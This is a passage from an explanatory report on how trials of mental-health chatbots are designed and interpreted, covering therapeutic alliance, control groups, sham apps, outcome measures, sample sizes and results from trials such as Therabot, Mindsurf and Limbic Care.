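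Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring hopefulness before anyone uses a chatbot and adjusting for it. They can also calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the whole indirect effect, though such a cause could still exist after either step.

In a trial with a waitlist control, researchers can't calculate path a at all, because people on a waiting list have no chatbot to rate. Giving them all the lowest possible score, 1, wouldn't solve this. Therabot's users averaged 3.59, so path a would be 2.59 by definition, and with the false path b from the example, researchers would wrongly attribute 3.1 points of improvement to the alliance. They can still compare alliance and symptoms within the chatbot group, but randomization doesn't strengthen that comparison. Therabot's trial used a waiting list, so even its large effect on symptoms can't show that the alliance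 was responsible.

The same limit can apply when the control group is active. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or do a different activity. The paper proposes that people who want more social contact see the chatbot as more human, and that seeing it this way increases its effect on their relationships. This idea was tested only within the Replika group, where neither the desire for contact nor the tendency to see the chatbot as human was randomized.

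Researchers can calculate path a, the chatbot's effect on alliance, if the control group also gets something to rate. In a trial of the chatbot XiaoE, the control group got an e-book and reported a weaker alliance than the chatbot users did, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. People can report an alliance even with an e-book, which is a reason to be careful about what the questionnaire measures.

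### Experiments with warmth and with labels

Randomly assigning a chatbot's warmth avoids the problem of hidden causes. Kirk and colleagues did this with five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions by altering the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They identified a pattern in those numbers that goes with relationship-seeking behavior, such as humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user, then added or subtracted it in different amounts. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

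People with the warmer versions felt better understood, by 10 points out of 100, and became more attached. After a month their emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, was no better. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which is consistent with only a trivial effect. Right after a conversation, warmer versions improved people's mood more, but this benefit shrank over the month.

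This is strong evidence that making a chatbot friendlier doesn't by itself improve the mental health of ordinary adults, but weaker evidence about patients. Many participants had few symptoms to relieve, some discussed politics instead of their feelings, and the chatbot offered no course of therapy. Feeling understood is also only part of an alliance. An alliance includes agreeing on treatment goals and tasks, and these participants had none to agree on.

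A smaller experiment did include a treatment. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, researchers added a social robot to an online therapy program. Participants reported a stronger alliance and stuck to the program better, but their PHQ-9 scores did not improve significantly. The program had only three sessions and most participants were fairly well at the start, so a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

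*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labeled some as human. Readers found the replies labeled as human more empathic. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathic they found it.

People rate AI responses more highly when they don't know the source. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025), six language models and eight trainee therapists responded to fictional patients. Two experts, who did not know who had written each response, gave the models an average of 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees 3.14.

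These blind ratings overstate what a chatbot's users will feel, because the users know they are talking to software. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which recipients felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but equally heard by both once the researchers labeled them correctly. That is still a good result for the chatbot, but it concerns how people feel after reading a reply, not whether their depression lifts over the following two months.

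### Real enough to work, or an imitation

The argument that the relationship is real enough begins with the patient's sense of being understood, which in human therapy predicts improvement better than how accurately the therapist understands them. If that feeling is what helps, it may not matter what produces it. In another experiment that *Third-party evaluators* describes, people benefited from 25 minutes of talking about their emotions whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

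A chatbot can also agree on goals and tasks in a practical sense. It can ask a lonely user what she wants to change, suggest that she call a friend by Friday, and ask on Saturday how the call went. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* concludes from users' accounts that something like an alliance exists even when no therapist is involved. Some people may find it easier to form one with software. Participants in the Spring Health pilot generally thought it would be easier to be honest with the chatbot than with a human therapist. Honesty matters because someone who is too ashamed to tell a therapist about binge eating can't work on it with that therapist.

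Critics argue that acceptance matters because the other person could have withheld it. Suppose a man tells his therapist that he stole money from his mother. The therapist may be shocked but keeps helping him, and he learns that someone can know this about him and not turn away. A chatbot would have kept responding whatever he said, so its response would teach him little about how people will treat him. A patient who insults a therapist and then repairs the relationship also practices a skill he may need at home, but he can't practice it with a chatbot because he can't hurt it.

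A good therapist also refuses some requests, such as endless reassurance for a patient whose need for it is the problem. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse, but the company may lose users if it does. The therapist answers to a licensing board for the decision, and a chatbot has no license. *A bridge, not a destination* raises the possibility that users project the relationship onto the software. The label experiments fit this view. So does Kirk and colleagues' finding that participants felt less understood as the month went on, whichever version they used, since a real relationship would normally deepen with time.

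Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different parts of the alliance. Agreeing on goals and tasks depends more on the partner's competence than on its vulnerability, and a chatbot may be competent enough. The bond depends more on who the partner is, and experiments so far give no sign that strengthening it relieves symptoms. A chatbot's limits probably matter most for patients whose main difficulty is relating to other people.

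### Assigning warmth and technique separately

Existing products can't show whether a chatbot helps through something like an alliance, because they combine warmth with technique. Hull and colleagues analyzed Ash's conversations and found empathic validation in 97% of the segments and help with rethinking negative thoughts in 46%, so almost everyone who received a technique also received warmth.

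A better trial would randomly assign participants to four versions of one chatbot. Two versions would only talk with users about their problems, one in a neutral tone and one in a warm tone. The other two, also one neutral and one warm, would add the same set of exercises. The table shows invented results, measured as average improvement on the PHQ-9.

| | Conversation only | Conversation with exercises |
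|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3 points | 4 points |
| Warm tone | 3 points | 6 points |

In this case, warmth has no effect without exercises, while exercises add 1 point in a neutral tone and 3 points in a warm one. This would support the view of many cognitive behavioral therapists that a good relationship helps patients do the work of therapy. The warm versions would do better with or without exercises if common factors accounted for most of the benefit, and the exercises would help equally in either tone if only specific ingredients mattered.

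The trial should use a moderately warm version, since participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues preferred that to the warmest one. The neutral version shouldn't be cold, because among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of that study, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) compared 169 app trials. They found that activity scheduling, an exercise in which users plan rewarding things to do, was among the techniques most strongly associated with improvement. The apps differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that activity scheduling works, but it is a reason to test it.

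Raters who don't know which version they are reading should check the transcripts for both warmth and technique. A language model that is only supposed to converse may start suggesting breathing exercises, because its training text is full of such advice.

Two small trials, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and Kuta's *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one. *GenAI-DBT* assigned 45 students to a general-purpose chatbot, a web page or a chatbot that taught skills from dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. Students kept up their practice in 71% of weeks with the skills chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. Conversation alone was apparently no better than a web page at keeping them practicing, although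 with about 15 students in each group the differences could be due to chance. Neither trial varied warmth separately, so a difference between the chatbots could come from their tone as well as their techniques.

The four-version trial should measure participants' expectations before they start, their alliance with the chatbot after about a week, and their symptoms at the end and some months later. It should also record how many exercises they complete and include a fifth group without a chatbot.

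Even this trial would test the effect of warmth rather than of the alliance itself, because researchers can only assign the chatbot's tone, not the alliance people form with it. Warmth could relieve symptoms in another way, such as by making people more hopeful. But if the warm versions clearly raised alliance scores and depression stayed the same, makers would have little reason to cite those scores as evidence that their chatbots treat depression.

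## Choosing the comparison group, the outcome and the size of a trial

Developers need to know whether a chatbot's benefits come from its warmth or its technique. A health service usually has the simpler question of whether its patients will do better with the chatbot than without it. The answer depends heavily on what the patients without the chatbot get instead.

### The choice of comparison group

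| Comparison group | What the trial can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Whether the chatbot beats waiting for it | People who are waiting may put off helping themselves |
| Assessment only | Whether the chatbot beats filling in questionnaires | Participants know they are getting nothing |
| Usual care | Whether the chatbot improves on what patients get now | Usual care ranges from nothing to weekly therapy |
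| Sham app | Whether the therapeutic content works | A convincing sham is hard to build for a conversation |
| General-purpose chatbot | Whether a purpose-built product beats one that people already have | Both may help, or neither |
| Human therapist | Whether the chatbot can replace some therapy | The trial must be large and the therapists good |

Chatbot trials have mostly used the easier comparisons. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists the control groups in one set of 18 trials, and the list includes no sham chatbot. Five trials used a waiting list, four gave people books, two offered usual care and two offered nothing.

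The name of a control group can be misleading, so readers should check what the researchers told participants. Kuta's trial had an "assessment-only" group, but everyone in it got access to the therapy chatbot after three weeks, so in practice they were on a waiting list.

About a fifth of young Americans already ask chatbots for mental health advice, so a usual-care group will now include some chatbot users. Researchers can forbid chatbot use, but the comparison would no longer resemble ordinary life. It is better to allow it and ask participants how often they do it.

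### How waitlists inflate the result

The best figures come from trials of psychotherapy for depression. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials, with 41,480 participants in total, and compared trials that used a waiting list for the comparison group with trials that used usual care.

| Average effect, in standard deviations | Waitlist trials | Usual-care trials |
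|---|---|---|
| Difference between therapy and control groups | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Improvement within the therapy group | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Improvement within the control group | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Therapy looked about 50% more effective in trials that compared it with a waiting list than in trials that used another kind of control group. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, and most of the gap arose because people on waiting lists improved less than other controls. The difference between the two effects, 0.32, is about as large as the whole benefit of antidepressants over placebo.

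People on a waiting list who expect treatment in eight weeks may see no point in calling a doctor or changing their routine now, while people in usual care have no such date to wait for. Usual care can also include real treatment, which would make the measured effect smaller than against a waiting list even if waiting did no harm. But an earlier review, summarized in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, found larger effects against waiting lists than against no treatment. This suggests that the promise of later treatment hinders improvement, although the same review found large effects against usual care too.

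*Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* reports 4,281 meta-analyses with different combinations of trials and methods. Effects were larger in the meta-analyses of trials with waitlist controls, so this pattern does not depend on one way of selecting trials.

There is less evidence for software. Every trial in the analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues included some human support. In *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth*, mindfulness apps reduced depression by 0.36 against no intervention and by 0.27 against an active control, but each figure comes from only two or three trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found effects 0.20 larger against passive controls, such as waiting lists, than against active ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 14 trials,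 the result leaves open whether passive controls inflate the effects of chatbots, and they may do so more than in psychotherapy.

A waiting list is still a reasonable comparison group for an early trial, because it costs little and every participant eventually gets the product, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot treats depression.

### What a sham chatbot should leave out

In the trials the FDA describes as typical, the sham matches the product in everything except the therapeutic element. Few developers of digital therapeutics have done this well. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) found 313 comparative studies of software for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Only 68 used a sham, and none had validated it beforehand.

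Most of the shams replaced the active part with something neutral. One sham app for psychosis showed only a timer, while the real app taught coping strategies. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* gave its control group attention and memory tasks instead of exercises with a coach.

Bos and colleagues explain that a sham can fail in two ways. If it is duller than the real product, people lose interest in it, and an ineffective product may appear to work. An effective product may appear useless if the sham contains some of the active ingredient, because both groups then improve.

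A chatbot is especially hard to match with a control condition because conversation may be the active ingredient. If the control group gets a page of articles instead, people who signed up to talk to an AI will know at once that they didn't get one. The trial of the companion chatbot Replika had this problem. Its control group played word games such as Wordle, which matched the daily habit of using Replika but which nobody could mistake for a companion.

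If the developer makes a sham version by keeping the conversation and removing only the exercises, participants may believe they have the real product, but the sham may also relieve depression.

Nobody yet knows whether friendly conversation has a therapeutic effect of its own. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots designed for companionship or emotional support had larger effects than those designed for specific tasks. But the analysis compared results from different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain this. Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random in a month-long experiment and found no benefit to emotional health. Until better evidence exists, researchers should treat a conversational sham as a possible treatment.

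Researchers can still design a useful trial by, for example, giving every group the same chatbot but assigning different topics. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people were randomly assigned to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Over the 28 days, more than 40% of the conversations in the personal group were mainly emotional support, compared with a much lower share in the other two groups. Assigning topics therefore changes what people talk about, but researchers still need to check the transcripts.

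Another option is to compare the chatbot with a version that lacks a single component. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress chatbot that remembers patterns in the user's life against a version that uses only the current conversation. Both versions recommend the same set of exercises and have instructions never to mention the trial groups. This design can show what the memory adds, but not whether the exercises help, because everyone gets them.

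A general-purpose chatbot is often the most useful comparison, since many people would use one anyway. Researchers can put both chatbots behind the same plain interface and tell participants only that they will talk to an AI. They should also keep the version constant. In Kuta's trial, ChatGPT switched people who reached its message limit to a smaller model, so the comparison product changed partway through a conversation.

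The strongest practical design for testing a treatment claim has three groups, which receive the purpose-built chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or usual care. Comparing the two chatbots shows what the purpose-built design adds, and comparing each with usual care shows whether either helps.

Developers who want a sham should test it first. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the sham was a real treatment, and participants' depression did not change significantly. A chatbot developer could run the same check in a few weeks. During the main trial, researchers should also ask participants which version they think they have.

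### Comparing a chatbot with human care

A chatbot that replaces some therapy sessions has to be nearly as good as a therapist, though it doesn't have to be better, because it may be cheaper and easier to reach. Researchers can test whether it is nearly as good with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, they set a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The chatbot passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss larger than that margin.

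Suppose the margin is 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, the standard deviation is 5, and the chatbot group finishes 0.3 points worse than the therapy group.

| People in each group | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 272 | 0.5 points better to 1.1 points worse | Non-inferior |
| 60 | 1.5 points better to 2.1 points worse | Inconclusive |

A company could truthfully say the smaller trial found "no significant difference" between the chatbot and therapy, even though the chatbot could still be 2 points worse. Kuta's comparison of two chatbots also found no significant difference, but its confidence interval ran from 0.46 standard deviations in favor of the therapy chatbot to 0.39 in favor of ChatGPT.

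The margin also has to be well below the benefit of therapy. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes a meta-analysis in which the benefit of psychotherapy for depression fell from 0.63 to 0.31 standard deviations after researchers removed waitlist trials and weaker studies and adjusted for unpublished results. If 0.31 is right, the example's margin of 0.24 would let a chatbot pass even if it lost about three-quarters of the benefit. A margin of 0.15 would preserve about half, but the trial would need roughly 700 people in each group.

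A non-inferiority trial is easier to pass if the therapists are badly trained or patients miss most sessions, because the chatbot then only has to match a weak treatment. Adding a usual-care group helps show whether the therapy worked in the trial. The type of human care also matters, because matching a nurse hotline would not show that a chatbot can match a course of psychotherapy. One trial in the review by Zhang and colleagues compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline among 124 people in Hong Kong.

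### Which outcomes show benefit

The main outcome should measure what the chatbot is claimed to improve. For depression, researchers usually choose a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which is cheap and measures symptoms directly. But participants who know they have the chatbot may rate their symptoms more optimistically.

An interviewer who doesn't know who used the chatbot can reduce this problem. Participants' expectations can still affect the score, because the interviewer relies on what they say. Interviews are worth the cost when a trial is meant to support a treatment claim, since a clinician can also confirm the diagnosis and respond if someone mentions suicide.

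Symptom scores don't measure everything patients want from treatment. A patient's PHQ-9 score may fall by 4 points while they still can't go to work. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) recommends also measuring functioning, relationships and work, and checking whether benefits last. Its review of 135 papers on language technology for mental health found that half relied only on automated measures, such as how closely a program's output matched a reference text. Developers can use such scores to compare versions of a program, but not to tell whether a patient recovered.

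Follow-up should be long enough to show whether people stay well. The FDA considers the usual course of the disorder and the expected length of treatment. About half of patients with depression relapse after a first episode, so a result at four weeks only weakly supports a treatment claim. A follow-up at six months or a year would be much more informative. Yet 37 of the 44 results that Zhang and colleagues combined had no follow-up. Long follow-up is a particular problem for waitlist trials because the comparison ends once the control group gets the chatbot.

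Developers often have plenty of data on satisfaction, empathy and use, but none of these establishes benefit. People can enjoy a chatbot and find its replies caring while their depression gets worse.

Time spent using an app is also a poor measure of outcome. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, found a correlation of 0.16 between app use and improvement, so use accounted for less than 3% of the differences in improvement between people. Time spent was significantly correlated with improvement in one of seven tests. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since people who are recovering may have more energy to use an app, while others may stop because they feel well. A company that earns money from use also has a reason to report high use as success.

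The studies in that review measured use in more than 40 ways. A developer who tries enough of these measures will probably find one that correlates with improvement.

### The smallest difference that matters

A trial with 5,000 people in each group could detect a difference of 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, which patients would be unlikely to notice. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how large a benefit must be to count as meaningful. The minimal important difference is the smallest difference that matters to patients.

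To estimate the minimal clinically important difference, researchers ask patients whether they feel better and compare the answers with their scores. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, interviewed 400 primary care patients in the UK four times, two weeks apart. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, looked for the change in score at which a patient has a 50% chance of feeling better, given how severe the symptoms were at the start. Because that change depends on initial severity, a single threshold for everyone is a simplification. Kuta uses about 3.3 points for the PHQ-9 and about 3.7 for the GAD-7.

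These thresholds describe change in one person, but a trial reports an average difference between groups. *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, a study of an Alzheimer's drug, explains a measure that fits trials better, called the smallest worthwhile difference. This is the smallest extra benefit over the alternative that people would need to accept a treatment's costs and side effects.

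A useful treatment can look worthless if its average benefit is judged against the improvement that would matter to an individual patient. An average advantage of 2 points could mean that one patient in five gained an extra 10 points and the rest gained nothing extra. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group had an important improvement.

Experts disagree about how large an average difference must be to matter. The 2019 review by Cuijpers and colleagues roughly estimates the threshold for depression at 0.24, based on what matters to patients. Critics of antidepressants have proposed 0.875, which *One (effect) size does not fit at all* rejects as far above what most treatments in psychiatry and general medicine achieve. Part of the disagreement is about who should judge improvement. On the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate depression, *Efficacy of new-generation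 antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* puts the threshold at 7 points when clinicians judge and about 4 when patients do.

An effect of 0.24 is a sensible target for planning a trial, because a smaller benefit would be hard to defend.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which they call 80% power. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is

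n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For an effect of 0.24, the formula gives about 272 people per group. If the researchers expect 20% to drop out, they must recruit 272 / 0.8 = 340 per group.

| Effect to detect (d) | Needed in each group | To recruit, with 20% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 272 | 340 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 123 |
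| 0.5 | 63 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 31 |

Halving the effect a trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of people it needs, so researchers can be tempted to assume a large effect. Kuta's team assumed an effect of 1.24, taken from an earlier trial with human therapists, and calculated that it needed only 16 people per group. It recruited more than that and described the study as a pilot, but the trial was still too small to detect a modest difference between two chatbots.

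*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average effect of 0.40 on depression, which would suggest a trial with 98 people per group. A developer comparing its product with ChatGPT should expect a smaller difference and plan a larger trial. A three-group trial able to detect a difference of 0.24 in every comparison would need to recruit about 1,020 people.

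Small trials also overestimate the effects they find. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.24, every significant result in the chatbot's favor will be more than double the true effect. When journals and companies publicize only the significant trials, readers see a series of large effects for a product with a small benefit.

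### Warning signs in a trial report

Researchers should register the main outcome publicly before they collect data. Otherwise they can measure depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, then present whichever improved. If a product has no effect, eight independent tests have about a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Kuta's team registered eight comparisons and corrected for the number of tests, which raised the p-value for its main depression result from 0.006 to 0.046. Readers should check whether any registered outcomes are missing from the published report.

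A completer analysis, which counts only people who finished the trial, can show a benefit where there is none. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in each group improve by 5 points and the other 40 don't improve. Both groups improve by 3 points on average. If the 40 chatbot users who didn't improve quit and everyone in the comparison group stays, the remaining chatbot users show an average improvement of 5 points, and the chatbot appears to have a 2-point advantage.

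An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by including all participants in their assigned groups, though it still requires assumptions about missing final scores. In Kuta's trial, the therapy chatbot did slightly better than ChatGPT on depression in this analysis but slightly worse among people who completed the program. Neither difference was significant, but the reversal shows that the choice of analysis can change which chatbot appears better.

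Uneven dropout is a warning even when the analysis includes everyone, because something about one group may be making people leave. Kuta's table lists 66% of the therapy chatbot group as dropouts, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the control group. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, so the two sets of figures evidently use different definitions of dropout. A trial report should state how many people in each group started, how many used the product as planned and how many provided final scores.

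It also matters who ran the trial. Researchers tend to find better results for treatments they believe in, and a developer also has money at stake. The risk of bias is greatest when the company recruits the participants, collects the scores and analyzes them. Kuta's team recruited partly through an app from the therapy chatbot's parent company, and participants had very favorable attitudes to AI from the start. Those with more positive attitudes were also more likely to complete the final survey. An independent team can recruit from ordinary clinics and keep the analysts from knowing which group is which, although some patients may still be reluctant to use a chatbot.

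## What the trials of chatbots have found

In most trials, people who used a chatbot became less depressed than people on a waiting list. When the comparison group also got something useful to do, such as a workbook or a writing exercise, the chatbot's advantage usually shrank or disappeared. Much of the apparent disagreement between trials comes from this difference in comparison groups.

### Scripted chatbots

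The early trials tested chatbots that followed a script. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community and randomly assigned them to two weeks of Woebot or a self-help e-book. Depression fell further in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44 according to a later review, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Participants knew which product they had, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot. The review also describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to group therapy led by a clinician, but it gives no effect size.

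Studies with weaker designs found larger effects. In the same review, a pilot trial comparing one chatbot with a waiting list had an effect size of 0.98 for depression. A study of another chatbot, with no comparison group, had an effect size of 1.53. The products were different, but one would expect this pattern if natural recovery is counted as part of the chatbot's effect.

In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 users of Wysa, which often appears in lists of tested chatbots. They measured therapeutic alliance and had no control group, so their study can't show that Wysa relieves symptoms.

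### Therabot and its two effect sizes

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz and colleagues, reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list, sent the Therabot group a daily prompt for four weeks, and measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

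After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. The standard deviation of these changes was about 6 points, so

d = (6.13 − 2.63) / 6 ≈ 0.58

The paper gives 0.845 for the same result, because the researchers used a different method. Their model compares the two groups' odds of having a score below any given level. It expresses the difference as an odds ratio, which they then converted to an effect size:

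d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

The 1.81 is the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve the model assumes. Reversing the calculation converts an effect size of 0.845 to an odds ratio of about 4.6.

The two methods differ mainly in what they treat as the normal spread of scores. The model estimates a separate starting level for each participant, which removes stable differences between people from the spread, so a 3.5-point difference is larger relative to the variation that remains. Dividing 3.5 by the standard deviation would give 0.845 only if the standard deviation were about 4.1 points instead of 6.

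Both numbers are valid, but 0.58 is better for comparing Therabot with other treatments, because most of their effect sizes also come from simple division. An effect of 0.58 means that about 72% of Therabot users improved more than the average person on the waiting list, whereas 0.845 would suggest 80%. If waiting lists inflate the effects of chatbots as much as those of psychotherapy, Therabot's effect against usual care would be closer to 0.4.

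Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), highlights a larger number, a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression. That figure compares Therabot users with their own earlier scores, but people on the waiting list also improved, by 43% as much as Therabot users in the first four weeks. The announcement also gives the trial's size as 106 people, which counts only those who got Therabot.

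The trial is good evidence that something about being in the Therabot group helped, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversation, the daily prompts, the expectation of benefit or the knowledge that a research team was paying attention. The 210 participants were also divided among three conditions, so the result for each condition comes from a smaller group. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* adds that none of the participants were taking medication for these conditions, unlike many psychiatric patients.

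### Mindsurf in Mexico

The largest of the recent trials took place outside a clinic. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress. They gave half the women the app Mindsurf. The others were effectively on a waiting list and received the app six months later.

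Over six months, the app group's mental health was 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Depression scores were about 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-8, and 50% of the app group had at least moderate depression at follow-up, compared with 62% of the others. Therabot's advantage at four weeks was 3.5 points, not the 1.5 points that Angelucci and colleagues give when they describe the two effects on depression as similar. However, Therabot's participants had been selected for particular disorders.

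Several features make this result more credible than most. The researchers declared no financial ties to the company. They analyzed participants in their assigned groups, and 82% answered the six-month survey, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other. To test whether participants were saying what the researchers wanted to hear, the researchers told a random subset of the women what they expected to find. The app's apparent benefit was no larger in that subset.

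This check doesn't rule out the effect of hope. Women who got the app knew they had it and may have felt better because they had been given help. In weekly WhatsApp messages, participants chose a happy, neutral or sad emoji, and after one week the app group was 10 percentage points more likely to choose the happy one. An improvement that fast could come from an early exercise or from the pleasure of getting something new. Novelty is less likely to explain a benefit that was still there at six months.

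The trial also can't show how much the chatbot contributed. Mindsurf includes a mood diary, self-assessments, and audio and guided exercises, as well as an AI agent trained in cognitive behavioral therapy techniques. The agent holds open conversations and directs users to the exercises. Nobody in the trial got the exercises without the agent, so a version with no AI might have worked just as well.

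#### Little use, lasting benefit

Most women soon stopped using Mindsurf. In the first week, 82% of the app group opened it, compared with 36% in week 8 and about 10% in the last week. Average use over six months was 242 minutes. Despite this, the effect on depression was almost as large at six months as at one month, though the effect on stress fell by half.

A second experiment tested whether more use would have helped. After three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the app group to keep full access and left the other half with only the mood diary. Those with full access used the app 39% more in total, an extra 68 minutes, but their mental health was no better. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between use and improvement, because the researchers assigned longer access at random. But it applies only to the later months, and cutting off access in the second week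 might have made a large difference.

Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned habits they could keep up without the app. The app group reported doing more breathing exercises, setting more boundaries and keeping a more regular sleep routine. In a mediation analysis, better sleep and healthier behavior accounted for 34% to 48% of the effect. But the researchers didn't randomize sleep itself, and women who felt less depressed for another reason would also have slept better.

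#### Psychotherapy and severe symptoms

In this trial, the app led more women to see a therapist, contrary to the worry that people will use these apps instead of therapy. Women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, an increase from about 15% to 20%. The increase was concentrated among women with moderate or severe distress at the start. Only four participants contacted a therapist through the app, so its referral feature doesn't explain the rise. Therapy accounted for at most 5% of the app's benefit in the researchers' analysis.

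Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common in the app group, a relative reduction of 27%, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. These are net figures, so they can't rule out harm to some women, though the researchers take them as evidence that the app did no harm. If the app had brought four women in every hundred out of severe depression and caused it in one, the rate would still have been about three points lower. The researchers also couldn't check for dangerous replies, because they had no access to the conversations.

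#### The cost estimate

Mindsurf costs institutions about $1 per user per month. Over six months, women with the app missed about two fewer days of work, worth $35 at Mexico's minimum wage, while the program cost $6. That estimate is modest and plausible. The researchers also calculate a benefit of about 400 times the cost, but this is much less reliable because it assumes that every woman who drops below the cut-off for moderate depression regains all the health that moderate depression takes away. A woman whose score falls from 10 to 9 has crossed the cut-off but still has most of her symptoms.

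### A wellness app that did not reduce depression

A chatbot can also improve well-being without relieving a disorder. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie recommends activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to either use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list.

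By week 6, students with the app reported more positive emotions, with an effect size of 0.33. They also became less lonely over the semester and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The students were not patients, so they had fewer symptoms to reduce.

The positive results are also less certain than they appear. The paper's main table has eleven tests, and eight have p-values between 0.013 and 0.040. None would remain significant after a simple correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This correction is strict when outcomes overlap, as these do, but a sizable effect should have produced some stronger results in a trial this large.

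Two of the researchers work for the company and sit on its board, and a third owns shares. Researchers without such ties collected the data. The trial provides some evidence that the app helps students feel more positive, but none that it treats depression.

### Chatbots compared with other self-help

The most informative trial for judging what conversation adds comes from Limbic, a company that sells to health services. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 540 US adults with above-threshold symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, one group used Limbic Care, an app in which a chatbot teaches CBT and offers emotional support. The other group got a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises.

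| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |

People spent almost four times as long with the chatbot as with the workbook but felt no better than the workbook group. The small difference in anxiety favored the workbook but was not statistically significant, and the workbook group had started with slightly worse anxiety. The researchers calculated that their results were about six times as likely if the two products worked equally well as if they didn't. This analysis covered only people who completed the last survey, but it is better evidence of similarity than a non-significant difference alone.

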